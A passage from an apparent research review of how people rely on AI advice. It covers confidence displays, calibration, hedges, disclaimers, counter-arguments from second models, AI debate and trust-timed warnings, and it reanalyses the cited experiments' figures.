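The teams had good reason to ignore the AIs' confidence scores, because choosing an answer by the AI's confidence did little better than chance when people and an AI disagreed. The scores also came from different systems, so 90% from one AI didn't mean the same as 90% from another. In one example, one AI gave the wrong chemical element with 93% confidence, while the other gave the right one with 87%.

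This study was observational, and teams may have turned to the scores only when they had nothing better to go on, which would make the scores look worse than they were. Even so, it is a useful contrast to Zhang and colleagues' income task, where workers saw calibrated confidence scores but knew little that the AI didn't. The trivia players knew plenty that the AI didn't, but their confidence scores were poor. Showing confidence scores helps people choose between their own answer and the AI's only when the scores are calibrated and the people know things the AI doesn't.

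### How people interpret a percentage

People may also give an accurate percentage too much or too little weight. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) built models that predicted rain and loan repayment, then calibrated them. Calibration cut the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency from about 9 percentage points to less than 1 for rain, and from about 6 points to less than 1 for loans. It hardly changed the models' accuracy.

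In the rain task, 150 people saw forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the loan task, 175 people read about borrowers, rated how likely they were to approve each loan, then saw the predicted chance of repayment and could change their rating. Each person saw 20 cases with one version of the model. People's ratings followed the calibrated probabilities about as closely as the uncalibrated ones, and calibration didn't significantly change their trust.

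Nizri and colleagues then added a correction from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. In this theory, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large probabilities as smaller. A standard formula for the weight w that people give to a probability p is:

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, which earlier researchers had estimated for Americans, a stated 90% feels like about 79%, and a stated 10% feels like about 17%. The correction reverses this distortion by deliberately displaying uncalibrated confidence, so that people perceive the true probability. If people treat 90% as 80%, for example, the system displays 90% when the true probability is 80%.

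People's ratings followed the corrected probabilities more closely than the calibrated ones in both tasks. Nizri and colleagues didn't report whether decisions improved, so this shows only that the corrected probabilities influenced people more. In the rain task, participants had only the forecast to go on, so it made sense to follow it closely. In the loan task, they also had the borrower's details, so following the AI more closely could have increased overreliance. The original models were also fairly well calibrated, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of correcting a badly overconfident AI.

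Nizri and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it should have been. Like persuasive rationales, exaggerated confidence can help people who reject too many right suggestions but harm those who follow too many wrong ones.

A person's own confidence can matter more than the AI's stated accuracy. Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 121 people to predict stock movements from short company reports. They then showed people an AI's prediction and told them its accuracy was either 51% or 80%, chosen at random. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's prediction when it differed from their own.

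| Person's confidence in their first answer | Stated accuracy 51% | Stated accuracy 80% |
|---|---|---|
| High | 16.0% | 29.8% |
| Low | 39.8% | 44.9% |

The higher figure nearly doubled switching among confident people but made no significant difference among unsure ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which the accuracy people observed had a greater effect on their acceptance of the AI's suggestions than its stated confidence did.

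### Confidence that rubs off on people

People have to compare the AI's confidence with their own to use a confidence display well, but the display can make that comparison less useful by changing how confident they feel. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to judge 40 cases alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone, in the same kind of income task as Zhang and colleagues. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was 80.4%.

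People's average confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's while they worked with it, and part of the change remained afterwards. Their accuracy without the AI's help stayed at about 64%. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 people were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to its confidence made them more overconfident. More confident people were slightly more accurate in the first stage (a correlation of 0.17), but this relationship was no longer significant in the later stages (0.06 and 0.03).

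Telling people after each case whether they had been right reduced the shift. But every group saw the AI's confidence, so practice or the suggestions themselves may explain part of the shift. Among the 90 people who used the AI as an advisor, those with poorly calibrated self-confidence rejected more correct suggestions, followed fewer wrong ones and were less accurate overall. These are correlations, so they don't show that showing the AI's confidence caused the errors.

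*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people were more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain, and that their confidence was more strongly related to the AI's certainty than to whether its advice was right.

### Fitting the AI's confidence to the person's

Calibration can fail even when people read the percentages correctly and their own confidence is informative. In the invented example below, a loan officer is either doubtful or hopeful about each borrower, and an AI gives a 40% or 60% chance of repayment. The table shows how many borrowers repay in each group, and all groups are the same size.

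| AI's stated chance of repayment | Officer doubtful | Officer hopeful |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% repay | 70% repay |
| 60% | 85% repay | 35% repay |

The AI is calibrated, since the rows average 40% and 60%. The officer's judgement is also somewhat informative, since 52.5% of the borrowers they feel hopeful about repay, compared with 47.5% of the others. The most accurate policy is to approve only the groups with repayment rates of 70% and 85%, which makes 77.5% of decisions correct. But this means refusing the borrowers whom the officer feels hopeful about and to whom the AI gives 60%. An officer who treats higher confidence as a reason to approve can get at most 70% right, by refusing only the borrowers whom they doubt and to whom the AI gives 40%. This pattern could arise if a misleading feature of the applications raised both the officer's hopes and the AI's estimate.

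Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that even when an AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated, the best policy can sometimes require trusting a less confident prediction more than a more confident one. This can happen because calibration holds on average across people's own levels of confidence but may fail at each particular level. They therefore proposed human alignment, which requires that the probability of the answer being correct never falls when the person's confidence, the AI's confidence or both rise. If this condition holds, there is an optimal policy in which higher confidence always counts in favour of the answer.

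One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the example, the officer would first state their confidence in each borrower. The system would then display 10% or 85% for the borrowers the officer doubted, and 70% or 35% for the others. By approving everyone above 50%, the officer would get 77.5% of the decisions right.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested the idea with a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile was red or black. They then saw the AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. Of the 703 participants, about 100 were in each of four groups, and the rest provided data for the realignment.

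In three groups, the AI was perfectly calibrated, but the researchers varied which cards players saw. For the least aligned group, they made red cards less likely to appear when the pile was redder than the AI's confidence implied, and more likely when it was less red. The cards these players saw therefore tended to mislead them about how the pile differed from what the AI's confidence implied. Among players whose first guess was not the best, those in the better-aligned groups ended with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the least aligned group.

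In the fourth group, the researchers kept the misleading cards and recalibrated the AI to fit the players' confidence. This raised the rate of best guesses by only about 2 points. The evidence for an increase was strong among players who had started with the best guess but weak among those who hadn't. This smaller gain shows better what a designer could achieve, because a designer can change the AI's display but usually not the evidence people start with.

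The card game also helps explain the null result in the income task. The players' cards gave them information beyond the AI's percentage, whereas the workers in the income task had little information that the AI lacked. But every player saw the AI's confidence, so the game doesn't measure the benefit of showing it.

### Hedges, highlights and disclaimers

Language models can also express uncertainty in words, such as "I'm not sure, but". These hedges are easy to read but less precise than percentages, since "probably" might mean 60% to one person and 90% to another. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes earlier work in which hedging made people less confident and less willing to accept answers, but no more accurate. Hedging seems to have made people more sceptical in general, though hedges that appeared mainly on wrong answers might help more.

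Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested highlighting the uncertain parts of GPT-4o's answers. They colored a word red if the model had given it a probability below about 37%, and pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. These probabilities apply to the choice of words, so a word in a correct answer may have a low probability because a synonym would fit as well, and every word of a wrong answer may have a high one.

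The researchers compared highlighting, a disclaimer telling people to verify the answer, and an implicit answer, which gave the reasoning but left people to work out the conclusion. A fourth group saw ordinary advice. The 400 participants answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then with the advice. The AI was right half the time on the LSAT questions.

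On the LSAT questions, highlighting and implicit answers both significantly reduced overreliance. People also followed fewer right suggestions, but not significantly fewer. Neither remedy significantly improved appropriate reliance, which Bo and colleagues measured as the rate of following right suggestions divided by the rate of following wrong ones. This was a lenient test, because people can raise the ratio just by becoming more sceptical of all suggestions. In the earlier example of 100 decisions, scepticism raises it from 1.4 to 2.1 even though people make more mistakes.

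The disclaimer was the exception on the LSAT questions, where it reduced both overreliance and underreliance and significantly improved the ratio. Because the same sentence appeared under right and wrong answers, people couldn't have used it to tell which answers to doubt, but it may have prompted them to check. Final accuracy didn't significantly improve, however, and the disclaimer had no such benefit on the bean task. Bo and colleagues caution that people may learn to ignore a warning they see every time.

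## Arguments against the suggestion, shown to one person

Unlike a disclaimer under every answer, a counter-argument can show people which suggestions to doubt. If only some suggestions come with a counter-argument, its presence is a warning. If all of them do, people have to judge each counter-argument, and the counter-arguments help only if those against wrong suggestions are more convincing than those against right ones.

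### Where counter-arguments come from

One source of counter-arguments is a second model that answers the same question. Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases right and make their mistakes independently. Both are right on 64 cases, both are wrong on 4, and they disagree on the other 32. The first model is right in 94% of the cases where they agree, but in only half of those where they disagree. The second model gives a different answer on 16 of the first model's 20 mistakes. But if both models make exactly the same mistakes, they never disagree, so the second provides no counter-arguments.

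A language model is easier to use, because it will argue against almost any answer on request. Suh, Alperin and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Just Translate, Agitate*, list prompts that make a language model play devil's advocate against another AI's explanations. One prompt has it point out where two methods of explaining the same prediction disagree, and another has it describe a small change to the case that would reverse the prediction. Suh and colleagues offer these prompts as starting points and didn't test them on people. If a language model objects to every suggestion, an objection alone doesn't indicate that a suggestion is wrong, so any benefit has to come from the content of the objection.

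### A second model that disagrees

*Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) tested counter-arguments from a second model on 178 people. Participants tried to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones written by people who had seen only the hotel's name and website. In earlier research, people working alone got at most 62% right. The first model got 87% right on a large set of reviews, and the second got 79%.

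Everyone saw the same 20 reviews with the same suggestions from the first model, which was right on 12 and wrong on 8. The researchers split the participants into four groups of about 45:

| Group | What people saw |
|---|---|
| Suggestion only | The first model's suggestion |
| Single explanation | The suggestion, with the words that supported it highlighted |
| Opposing model | The same as the single explanation, plus the second model's opposite answer and the words that supported it |
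| Mixed evidence | The suggestion, with the first model's evidence both for and against it highlighted |

People who saw the opposing model followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw a single explanation (p < 0.001). Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups.

Reingold and colleagues see the accuracy result as encouraging, because accuracy would have dropped if people had only become more likely to reject right suggestions. But if accuracy truly did not change, people rejected as many extra right suggestions as extra wrong ones. That is only slightly better than rejecting suggestions at random, which would have meant rejecting three right ones for every two wrong ones.

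Trading less overreliance for more underreliance would look worse with a more accurate AI. Accuracy on these 20 reviews would stay the same if overreliance fell by 15 percentage points and underreliance rose by 10. With an AI that is right 87% of the time, the same changes would lower people's accuracy by almost 7 points. The difference in accuracy was not significant, but the opposing model may still have caused a small gain or loss that the experiment missed.

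The mixed-evidence group helps rule out the possibility that the opposing model made people more careful only because they had more to read or saw some contrary evidence. That group also saw evidence on both sides, but they followed significantly more wrong suggestions than the group with the opposing model (p = 0.009). So it seems to matter that the contrary evidence came from a second model with a different answer. The experiment can't show whether people responded to the second model's evidence or just to its disagreement, because no group saw its answer without the highlighted words. A few people said they followed whichever answer had more highlighting, which is a poor way to judge an argument.

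The researchers chose only reviews on which the two models disagreed, so every suggestion came with an objection from the second model, and the objections didn't show which suggestions were riskier. In normal use, objections would be much less frequent, because the models disagreed on only 32 of the 320 reviews in the test set. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so the first model, which was the more accurate overall, was wrong on at most 15 of the 32. It made 38 mistakes in the whole test set, so at least 23 of them would have reached people without an objection.

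Reingold and colleagues also tried training second models to disagree more. The table converts their percentages, averaged over five training runs, into approximate numbers of reviews.

| Training method | Disagreements | Second model right |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for agreeing: none | 28 | 15 |
| Penalty for agreeing: strongest | 53 | 14 |
| Extra weight on the first model's mistakes: none | 28 | 11 |
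| Extra weight on the first model's mistakes: strongest | 48 | 15 |

The penalty nearly doubled the number of objections without catching any more mistakes. Giving extra weight to the first model's mistakes caught about 4 more of them but also raised about 16 more false alarms.

### Second opinions without reasons

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, showed people a second opinion without an argument. In their first experiment, 428 people judged whether 20 movie reviews were positive or negative, with an AI that was right on 15 of them. Three groups also saw another person's answer to each review. The researchers had collected these answers in advance and picked people who agreed with the AI on about 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews.

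Second opinions significantly lowered overreliance and raised underreliance in all three groups. Overreliance fell most when the second opinions disagreed with the AI most often. Overall accuracy didn't change significantly, though people took longer and became more confident in their correct decisions. The results were much the same in a second experiment with 516 people, whether the researchers said that the second opinion came from a person or from another AI.

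This is the same pattern Reingold and colleagues found, but without any arguments. It suggests that much of the effect of an opposing model may come from the disagreement itself, though the comparison is rough because the two experiments used different tasks.

Many of the objections were wrong, so accuracy didn't improve. The people who agreed least with the AI opposed it on about 14 of the 20 reviews. The AI was wrong on 5, so at least 9 of those objections were to correct suggestions.

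In a third experiment with 336 people, Lu and colleagues let some participants choose when to see a second opinion, hoping this would help them avoid some of these bad objections. As a group, these participants again showed lower overreliance and higher underreliance. But those who requested at least one opinion followed fewer wrong suggestions than comparable people without the option, and didn't reject more right ones. This happened only when the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI. Because this comparison depends partly on what people chose to do, it is weaker evidence than a comparison of whole groups. It still gives some reason to show counter-arguments selectively, for example only when a person's trust is high.

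### Both sides from one language model

When a language model writes the counter-argument, people have to rely on its content. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 participants, in five groups of 16, to judge whether claims were true. Each participant judged 20 claims, which other people had written to be hard to check. Half the claims were false.

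One group saw a single explanation from ChatGPT (the mid-2023 version of GPT-3.5) that included its answer, which was right for 78% of the claims. For a second group, Si and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same Wikipedia passages twice, asking once why the claim was true and once why it was false, and showed both replies side by side without saying which answer ChatGPT favoured. They call this a contrastive explanation. A third group read only the Wikipedia passages, a fourth saw both the passages and the single explanation, and a fifth had no help.

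The table shows how often people judged claims correctly, depending on whether ChatGPT's single explanation gave the right answer. The last row gives the signal detection index from the example of 100 decisions, calculated here from the group averages. A higher index means better discrimination.

| | No help | Single explanation | Both sides | Wikipedia passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when ChatGPT was right | 61% | 87% | 73% | 79% |
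| Correct when ChatGPT was wrong | 49% | 35% | 56% | 54% |
| Discrimination index | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.91 |

Seeing both sides made people much better at avoiding ChatGPT's mistakes than seeing a single explanation, but it also made them miss more of its right answers. Both differences were significant. The index barely changed, which suggests that people became less inclined to accept ChatGPT's answer rather than better at telling when it was right. By the break-even rule, showing both sides beats a single explanation only when the AI is right less than 60% of the time. ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, so showing both sides would lower accuracy by about 6 points.

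The Wikipedia passages gave the highest index, though with 16 people per group this could easily be due to chance. People spent about two and a half minutes per claim with the passages, compared with one minute with the single explanation. They were no more accurate when shown both the passages and the single explanation than when shown the passages alone.

Participants also wrote down how they had decided. In the group that saw both sides, the most common method was to pick the stronger argument (41.8% of responses). This works if the false side has a visible flaw. For example, ChatGPT's argument against the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons was that it has 14, which supports the claim. But for the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins, ChatGPT's argument in favor was that he was third, and its argument against was that he was fifth. Both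 read well, and someone who didn't know the answer had little basis for choosing between them.

In another 26.9% of responses, people noticed that both arguments supported the same answer. This was a useful hint that there was no good case for the other side, but people had it only because ChatGPT failed to argue for that side as instructed.

### Exam problems and reasoning traces

Palod and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2026 with newer models. They gave high school graduates eight physics, chemistry and maths problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. Most participants could follow an explanation of such a problem but not solve it themselves. For each problem, participants saw an answer from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and earned 25 cents if they correctly judged whether it was right. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

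The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only R1's answer. The other four also saw, respectively, R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, an explanation of why the answer was right, and a two-sided explanation. A second model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the two explanations after R1 had answered. For the two-sided one, the researchers prompted V3 to give reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect.

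| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.1% |
| Supporting explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.0% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 57.5% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.5% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% |

(The accuracy figures come from the paper's appendix and match the acceptance rates. The main text gives slightly different ones, including 60.4% for reasoning traces.)

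Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They write that no other group accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the group shown the answer alone, but in their results, people who saw reasoning summaries did. So did people who saw reasoning traces, although their rate for wrong answers was only 0.2 points lower. The gap between the two rates was as large with traces as with two-sided explanations.

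The paper's description of reasoning traces as persuasive but not informative doesn't fit the results either. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, whereas mere persuasion would have raised both.

The differences are also small in absolute terms. The acceptance rates for wrong answers work out at 45 out of 96 with two-sided explanations and 52 out of 96 with the answer alone, which suggests that each of these groups had 24 people rather than 25. In the appendix, a statistical model that allows for differences between people and problems gives these results:

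| Two-sided explanation compared with | Outcome | p |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Accuracy | 0.032 |
| Answer only | Wrong answers accepted | 0.156 |
| Answer only | Right answers accepted | 0.112 |
| Supporting explanation | Wrong answers accepted | 0.017 |
| Supporting explanation | Accuracy | 0.464 |
| Reasoning trace | Accuracy | 0.933 |

Two-sided explanations improved accuracy over the answer alone, but neither of the two changes behind that improvement was significant. The raw difference in accuracy was 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 17.0. The p-value of 0.032 would not be significant after a standard correction for the researchers' four accuracy comparisons. The evidence that two-sided explanations help is promising but weak, and there is no evidence that they help more than reasoning traces.

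The comparison with supporting explanations is more useful in practice because people usually see that kind. Replacing the supporting explanation with a two-sided one lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 11.1 points and of right answers by 6.3 points. By the break-even rule, this improves accuracy only when the AI is right less than about 64% of the time. Si and colleagues' results gave a similar threshold, 60%, with a different task and an older model.

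Two-sided explanations may also hurt people who already know the answer. When participants said they knew it immediately, their accuracy was 80.0% with R1's answer alone and 61.5% with the two-sided explanation. When they said they might solve the problem given more time, their accuracy was 47.4% with the answer alone and 64.0% with the two-sided explanation. A list of objections could plausibly make people doubt what they know, but these subgroups are small, so the pattern needs a larger test.

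The objections were often weak. In the example that Palod and colleagues print, R1 correctly evaluates an integral. The argument against its answer is a list of possible mistakes, such as misapplying a symmetry rule, with no evidence that R1 made any of them. A reader who notices this has a good reason to accept the answer. But a model could write the same kind of list about a wrong answer and miss the actual mistake, so the reader couldn't tell from the list whether the answer was right.

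### Arguing against the person instead

The devil's advocate in *Beyond Recommender* argued against the person's first answer, even when the AI agreed with it. This differs from arguing against the AI's suggestion, because when the person and the AI disagree, the devil's advocate pushes the person towards another answer, which may be the AI's.

The 140 participants sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics, a task that people in a pilot did with about 80% accuracy. The AI was right on either 90% or 65% of the items, and participants knew its accuracy. It took one of three roles. As a recommender, it gave its answer and highlighted words for and against it. As an analyser, it highlighted evidence for and against each category and marked the two most likely, but gave no answer. As a devil's advocate, it highlighted only evidence against the person's choice and marked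 one alternative to consider.

With the stronger AI, people were significantly more accurate when it acted as a recommender than when it acted as an analyser or devil's advocate. With the weaker AI, they were most accurate when it acted as an analyser, but only the difference from the devil's advocate was significant. This is roughly what the break-even rule predicts, since withholding a suggestion does more harm when the suggestion is usually right.

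The results on overreliance need more caution. The stronger AI was wrong on only 2 of the 20 items, and each group had just over 20 people. With this stronger AI, the only significant difference in overreliance was between the devil's advocate and the analyser, so the experiment doesn't show that the devil's advocate did better than an ordinary recommendation. When the AI was wrong, the researchers also counted any wrong final answer as overreliance, even if the person had chosen a different wrong category.

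With the weaker AI, when a person's initial answer and the AI's were both wrong, people ended up right more often with the analyser or the devil's advocate than with the recommender. The researchers didn't test this difference for significance because there were so few such cases.

Participants were reluctant to keep using the devil's advocate at either level of AI accuracy, and with the more accurate AI they found it more mentally demanding than the analyser.

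### Debate in turns

Showing both sides once is like a debate with a single turn. In a longer debate, two people or AI systems defend different answers and can reply to each other, while a judge who knows less than they do decides who is right. The replies could make mistakes easier to find, because each side has a reason to point out the other's.

Arguments didn't help human judges in the first experiments. Parrish and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, asked people who knew a long text to write arguments for a right and a wrong answer to a question about it. These arguments didn't make judges who hadn't read the whole text more accurate, although selected passages did. A follow-up added a second round of counter-arguments, which didn't help either.

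Later studies found larger benefits. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after questioning a single expert who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters on a similar task. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without help. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues found that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between two AIs than after talking to one.

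It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from taking turns. Michael's and Khan's debaters could quote the story, and the software marked which quotes were genuine, so judges had some evidence that the debaters couldn't invent. This evidence may matter more than the replies. Selected passages also helped Parrish's judges, and sources helped the people in Kim and colleagues' experiment. In these debates, the judge also chooses between two answers that are equally likely to be correct, rather than deciding whether to accept a suggestion from an AI that is usually right. The results therefore don't show how many right suggestions people would reject if every suggestion came with a debate.

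### What more persuasive models change

Most of these experiments used models that were much less persuasive than current ones. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These results don't measure whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones, but they suggest that a one-sided rationale for a wrong suggestion will become harder to resist.

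It is less obvious how better models would affect two-sided explanations. If people pick the stronger argument, their accuracy depends on how much stronger the argument for the right answer is. A model that argues both sides more skilfully might leave this difference unchanged, but it could also shrink it by hiding the weaknesses of the wrong side. Some people in Si and colleagues' experiment got the answer right because ChatGPT contradicted itself or accidentally argued for the wrong side. Better models should make fewer of these mistakes, which would remove some of the clues that made showing both sides useful.

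Khan and colleagues found the opposite in debates. When they made the debaters more persuasive, other language models acting as judges became more accurate. This may be because a skilled debater can expose an opponent's false argument, whereas nobody answers the arguments in a two-sided explanation. If so, one-shot counter-arguments would become less useful as models grew more persuasive, while debates would keep more of their value but require more reading for every suggestion.

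## Whether timing, delay or a warning explains the effect

A counter-argument gives people a reason to doubt the AI's suggestion, but it also makes them spend longer on the case and reminds them that the AI can be wrong. If counter-arguments appear only occasionally, they also interrupt people's routine. Any of these effects could reduce overreliance. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, second opinions reduced it without giving any reasons, so the content of a counter-argument may matter less than it seems.

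If the delay explains the effect, a timer could replace the counter-argument, which would remove the risk of a language model inventing objections. A single sentence at the start of the task might be enough if the effect comes from the reminder.

### Counter-arguments for people with high trust

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested whether counter-arguments work better if people see them only when their trust in the AI is high. For each of 30 cases, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's suggestion and its stated confidence, and could then change their answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

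Laypeople answered two-option school science questions, in groups of 30. Doctors chose among four diagnoses for synthetic patients, in groups of 20. Working alone, the laypeople got 67% right and the doctors 74%. Both tasks used a calibrated AI that was right 71% of the time. Other laypeople answered the science questions with an overconfident AI that was right 64% of the time.

When doctors disagreed with the AI, their trust in it made a large difference to what they did. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

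The researchers then added counter-arguments written by GPT-4o, a 2024 language model. One group saw them only after rating their trust above 8, another saw them on every case, and a third never saw them. Showing them only at high trust reduced overreliance in high-trust cases by 10 to 23% across the three settings and raised accuracy by 8 to 20%. Showing them every time helped less. With the overconfident AI, people with high trust did worse with a counter-argument on every case than with none.

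Srinivasan and Thomason don't say whether these figures are percentage points or relative changes, but percentage points are more likely. A relative fall of 10% from the doctors' 26% would be less than 3 points. A group of 20 doctors saw about 174 wrong suggestions across all levels of trust, so a fall that small would mean at most about five changed decisions.

People who saw rationales supporting the suggestion only when their trust was low (below 5) rejected fewer correct suggestions. Another group saw supporting rationales at low trust and counter-arguments at high trust, and got the benefits of both.

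All these results come from small numbers of people. In a separate analysis, the researchers included only people with at least three relevant cases, which left most groups with fewer than 10 people from whom to calculate overreliance or underreliance at high or low trust.

### More doubt or better discrimination

These accuracy gains don't by themselves show that people got better at spotting wrong suggestions. Srinivasan and Thomason counted only cases in which the person first disagreed with the AI, and the AI is right less often in those cases than overall. If p is the AI's accuracy, h is the person's accuracy alone, and their mistakes are independent, then on a question with two options:

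share of disagreements where the AI is right = p(1 − h) ÷ [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)h]

On the science questions, this gives about 55% for the calibrated AI and 47% for the overconfident one. By the break-even rule, general scepticism towards the calibrated AI would improve accuracy in these cases if overreliance fell by more than about 1.2 times the rise in underreliance. The multiplier would be about 0.9 for the overconfident AI and more than nine for an AI that is right 95% of the time.

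Another reported figure does suggest that people got better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. Srinivasan and Thomason also measured total inappropriate reliance, apparently the sum of overreliance and underreliance. In high-trust cases it fell by 19 to 36%, more than overreliance did. Whether these figures are percentage points or relative changes, underreliance must also have fallen in at least one setting. General scepticism can't explain why people who read an objection would reject fewer right suggestions.

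The way GPT-4o wrote the counter-arguments might explain the effect. The researchers told it to write as if it believed the suggestion, then give one or two reasons why the suggestion might be wrong. One science question asked which property of water makes it a good solvent for salts, and the AI correctly suggested strong polarity. GPT-4o's counter-argument called strong polarity the primary reason and added that low pH could help with certain salts. Most readers would probably take that as support for the suggestion.

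GPT-4o may also have been more accurate than the AI it was criticising, an advantage that a model lacks when it criticises its own answers. The simulated AI made its mistakes at random, even on easy questions, whereas GPT-4o could probably answer most school science questions correctly. Its objections to wrong suggestions could therefore have been much better than its objections to right ones.

### The moment or the rarity

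One group saw counter-arguments only when trust was high, and another saw them every time. Both groups read the same kind of counter-argument in high-trust cases, so the content can't easily explain why the first group did better. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people may read counter-arguments less closely when they see them on every case.

The high-trust cases in the two groups may also have come from different kinds of people. Someone who reads an objection to every suggestion and still rates their trust at 9 or 10 is probably unusually uncritical. Without the constant objections, more critical people may give such ratings too. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, but the counter-arguments could then have affected later trust ratings.

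Even if the difference is real, it could arise because the counter-arguments were rare, rather than because they were timed to users' trust. Testing this would require another group that sees the same number of counter-arguments at random moments. If that group did equally well, designers could show occasional counter-arguments without knowing how much each user trusts the AI.

Trust is hard to infer from behaviour. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five methods of estimating it from the history of each person's decisions and the AI's performance. The best estimates correlated at only 0.51 with people's own ratings. No method scored above 0.5 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of high-trust or low-trust moments a method finds with the share of its detections that are correct. Asking people to rate their trust avoids the problem, and in one comparison it barely changed their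 accuracy or reliance. But people at work might tire of rating an AI after every decision, and they rarely learn the correct answer straight away.

### With a real language model

In their last experiment, Srinivasan and Thomason replaced the simulated AI with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024. It answered each science question ten times, with reasoning, and suggested its most common answer. People with low trust saw the reasoning from one of the answers that matched the suggestion, while people with high trust saw the reasoning from one that differed, if any did. A comparison group saw no explanations. Each group had 30 people.

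| | No explanations | Explanations chosen by trust |
|---|---|---|
| Underreliance when trust was below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Overreliance when trust was above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Accuracy when trust was below 5 or above 8 | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Overreliance at high trust fell by 14 percentage points, and accuracy rose by 9.4 percentage points. The table doesn't give underreliance at high trust, so it doesn't show whether the counter-arguments also made people reject more correct suggestions.

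In this version, a counter-argument could appear only when the model had given different answers to the same question, which is a sign that its suggestion may be wrong. The presence of a counter-argument could therefore have helped people, regardless of its content.

### A pause without an argument

Srinivasan and Thomason also slowed people down without giving them any new argument, but only on science questions with the calibrated AI. When trust was high, people saw the suggestion and a request to consider it carefully, then had to wait 10 seconds before giving their final answer. This reduced total inappropriate reliance and raised accuracy.

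When trust was low, people instead waited 10 seconds before seeing the suggestion, while a message told them the AI was thinking. This did little to reduce inappropriate reliance. A delay may help only when people already have a suggestion to think about. But people's trust also differed between the two delays, and only one delay came with a request to think carefully, so the comparison doesn't show whether timing made the difference.

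The simulated AI's mistakes were random and unrelated to anyone's trust, so the pause gave people no information about which suggestions to reject. It could only help them use what they already knew. Under the cost-benefit account from the maze experiments, a forced pause may do this because people lose the time anyway, so checking takes less extra time. If so, a pause should help most when people could find the error themselves, and do little when they lack the knowledge.

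The experiments don't show how much of the benefit of counter-arguments came from the arguments themselves and how much from the extra time. The supporting rationales came with a 15-second wait, but Srinivasan and Thomason don't say whether the counter-arguments did too. Even without an enforced wait, the counter-arguments took time to read. The researchers asked GPT-4o to keep each one under 100 words, and 100 words take 25 seconds to read at 240 words a minute.

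### General warnings

A general warning tells people that the AI makes mistakes, without saying where. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested such warnings in three experiments. Participants sorted pictures of tissue samples as positive or negative for an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. In the first part, a simulated AI suggested an answer for each of 60 samples. It was wrong on the ten samples with a particular mix of colours and right on the other 50. In the second part, participants sorted 25 more samples without the AI.

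In the first experiment, each of 175 students read beforehand that 20% of the AI's suggestions were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. In the second, with 198 people, and the third, with 243, some participants read a more general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes.

The table shows how often people followed the AI's wrong suggestions, and how often, later and on their own, they misjudged samples with the same mix of colours. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two equal-sized subgroups.

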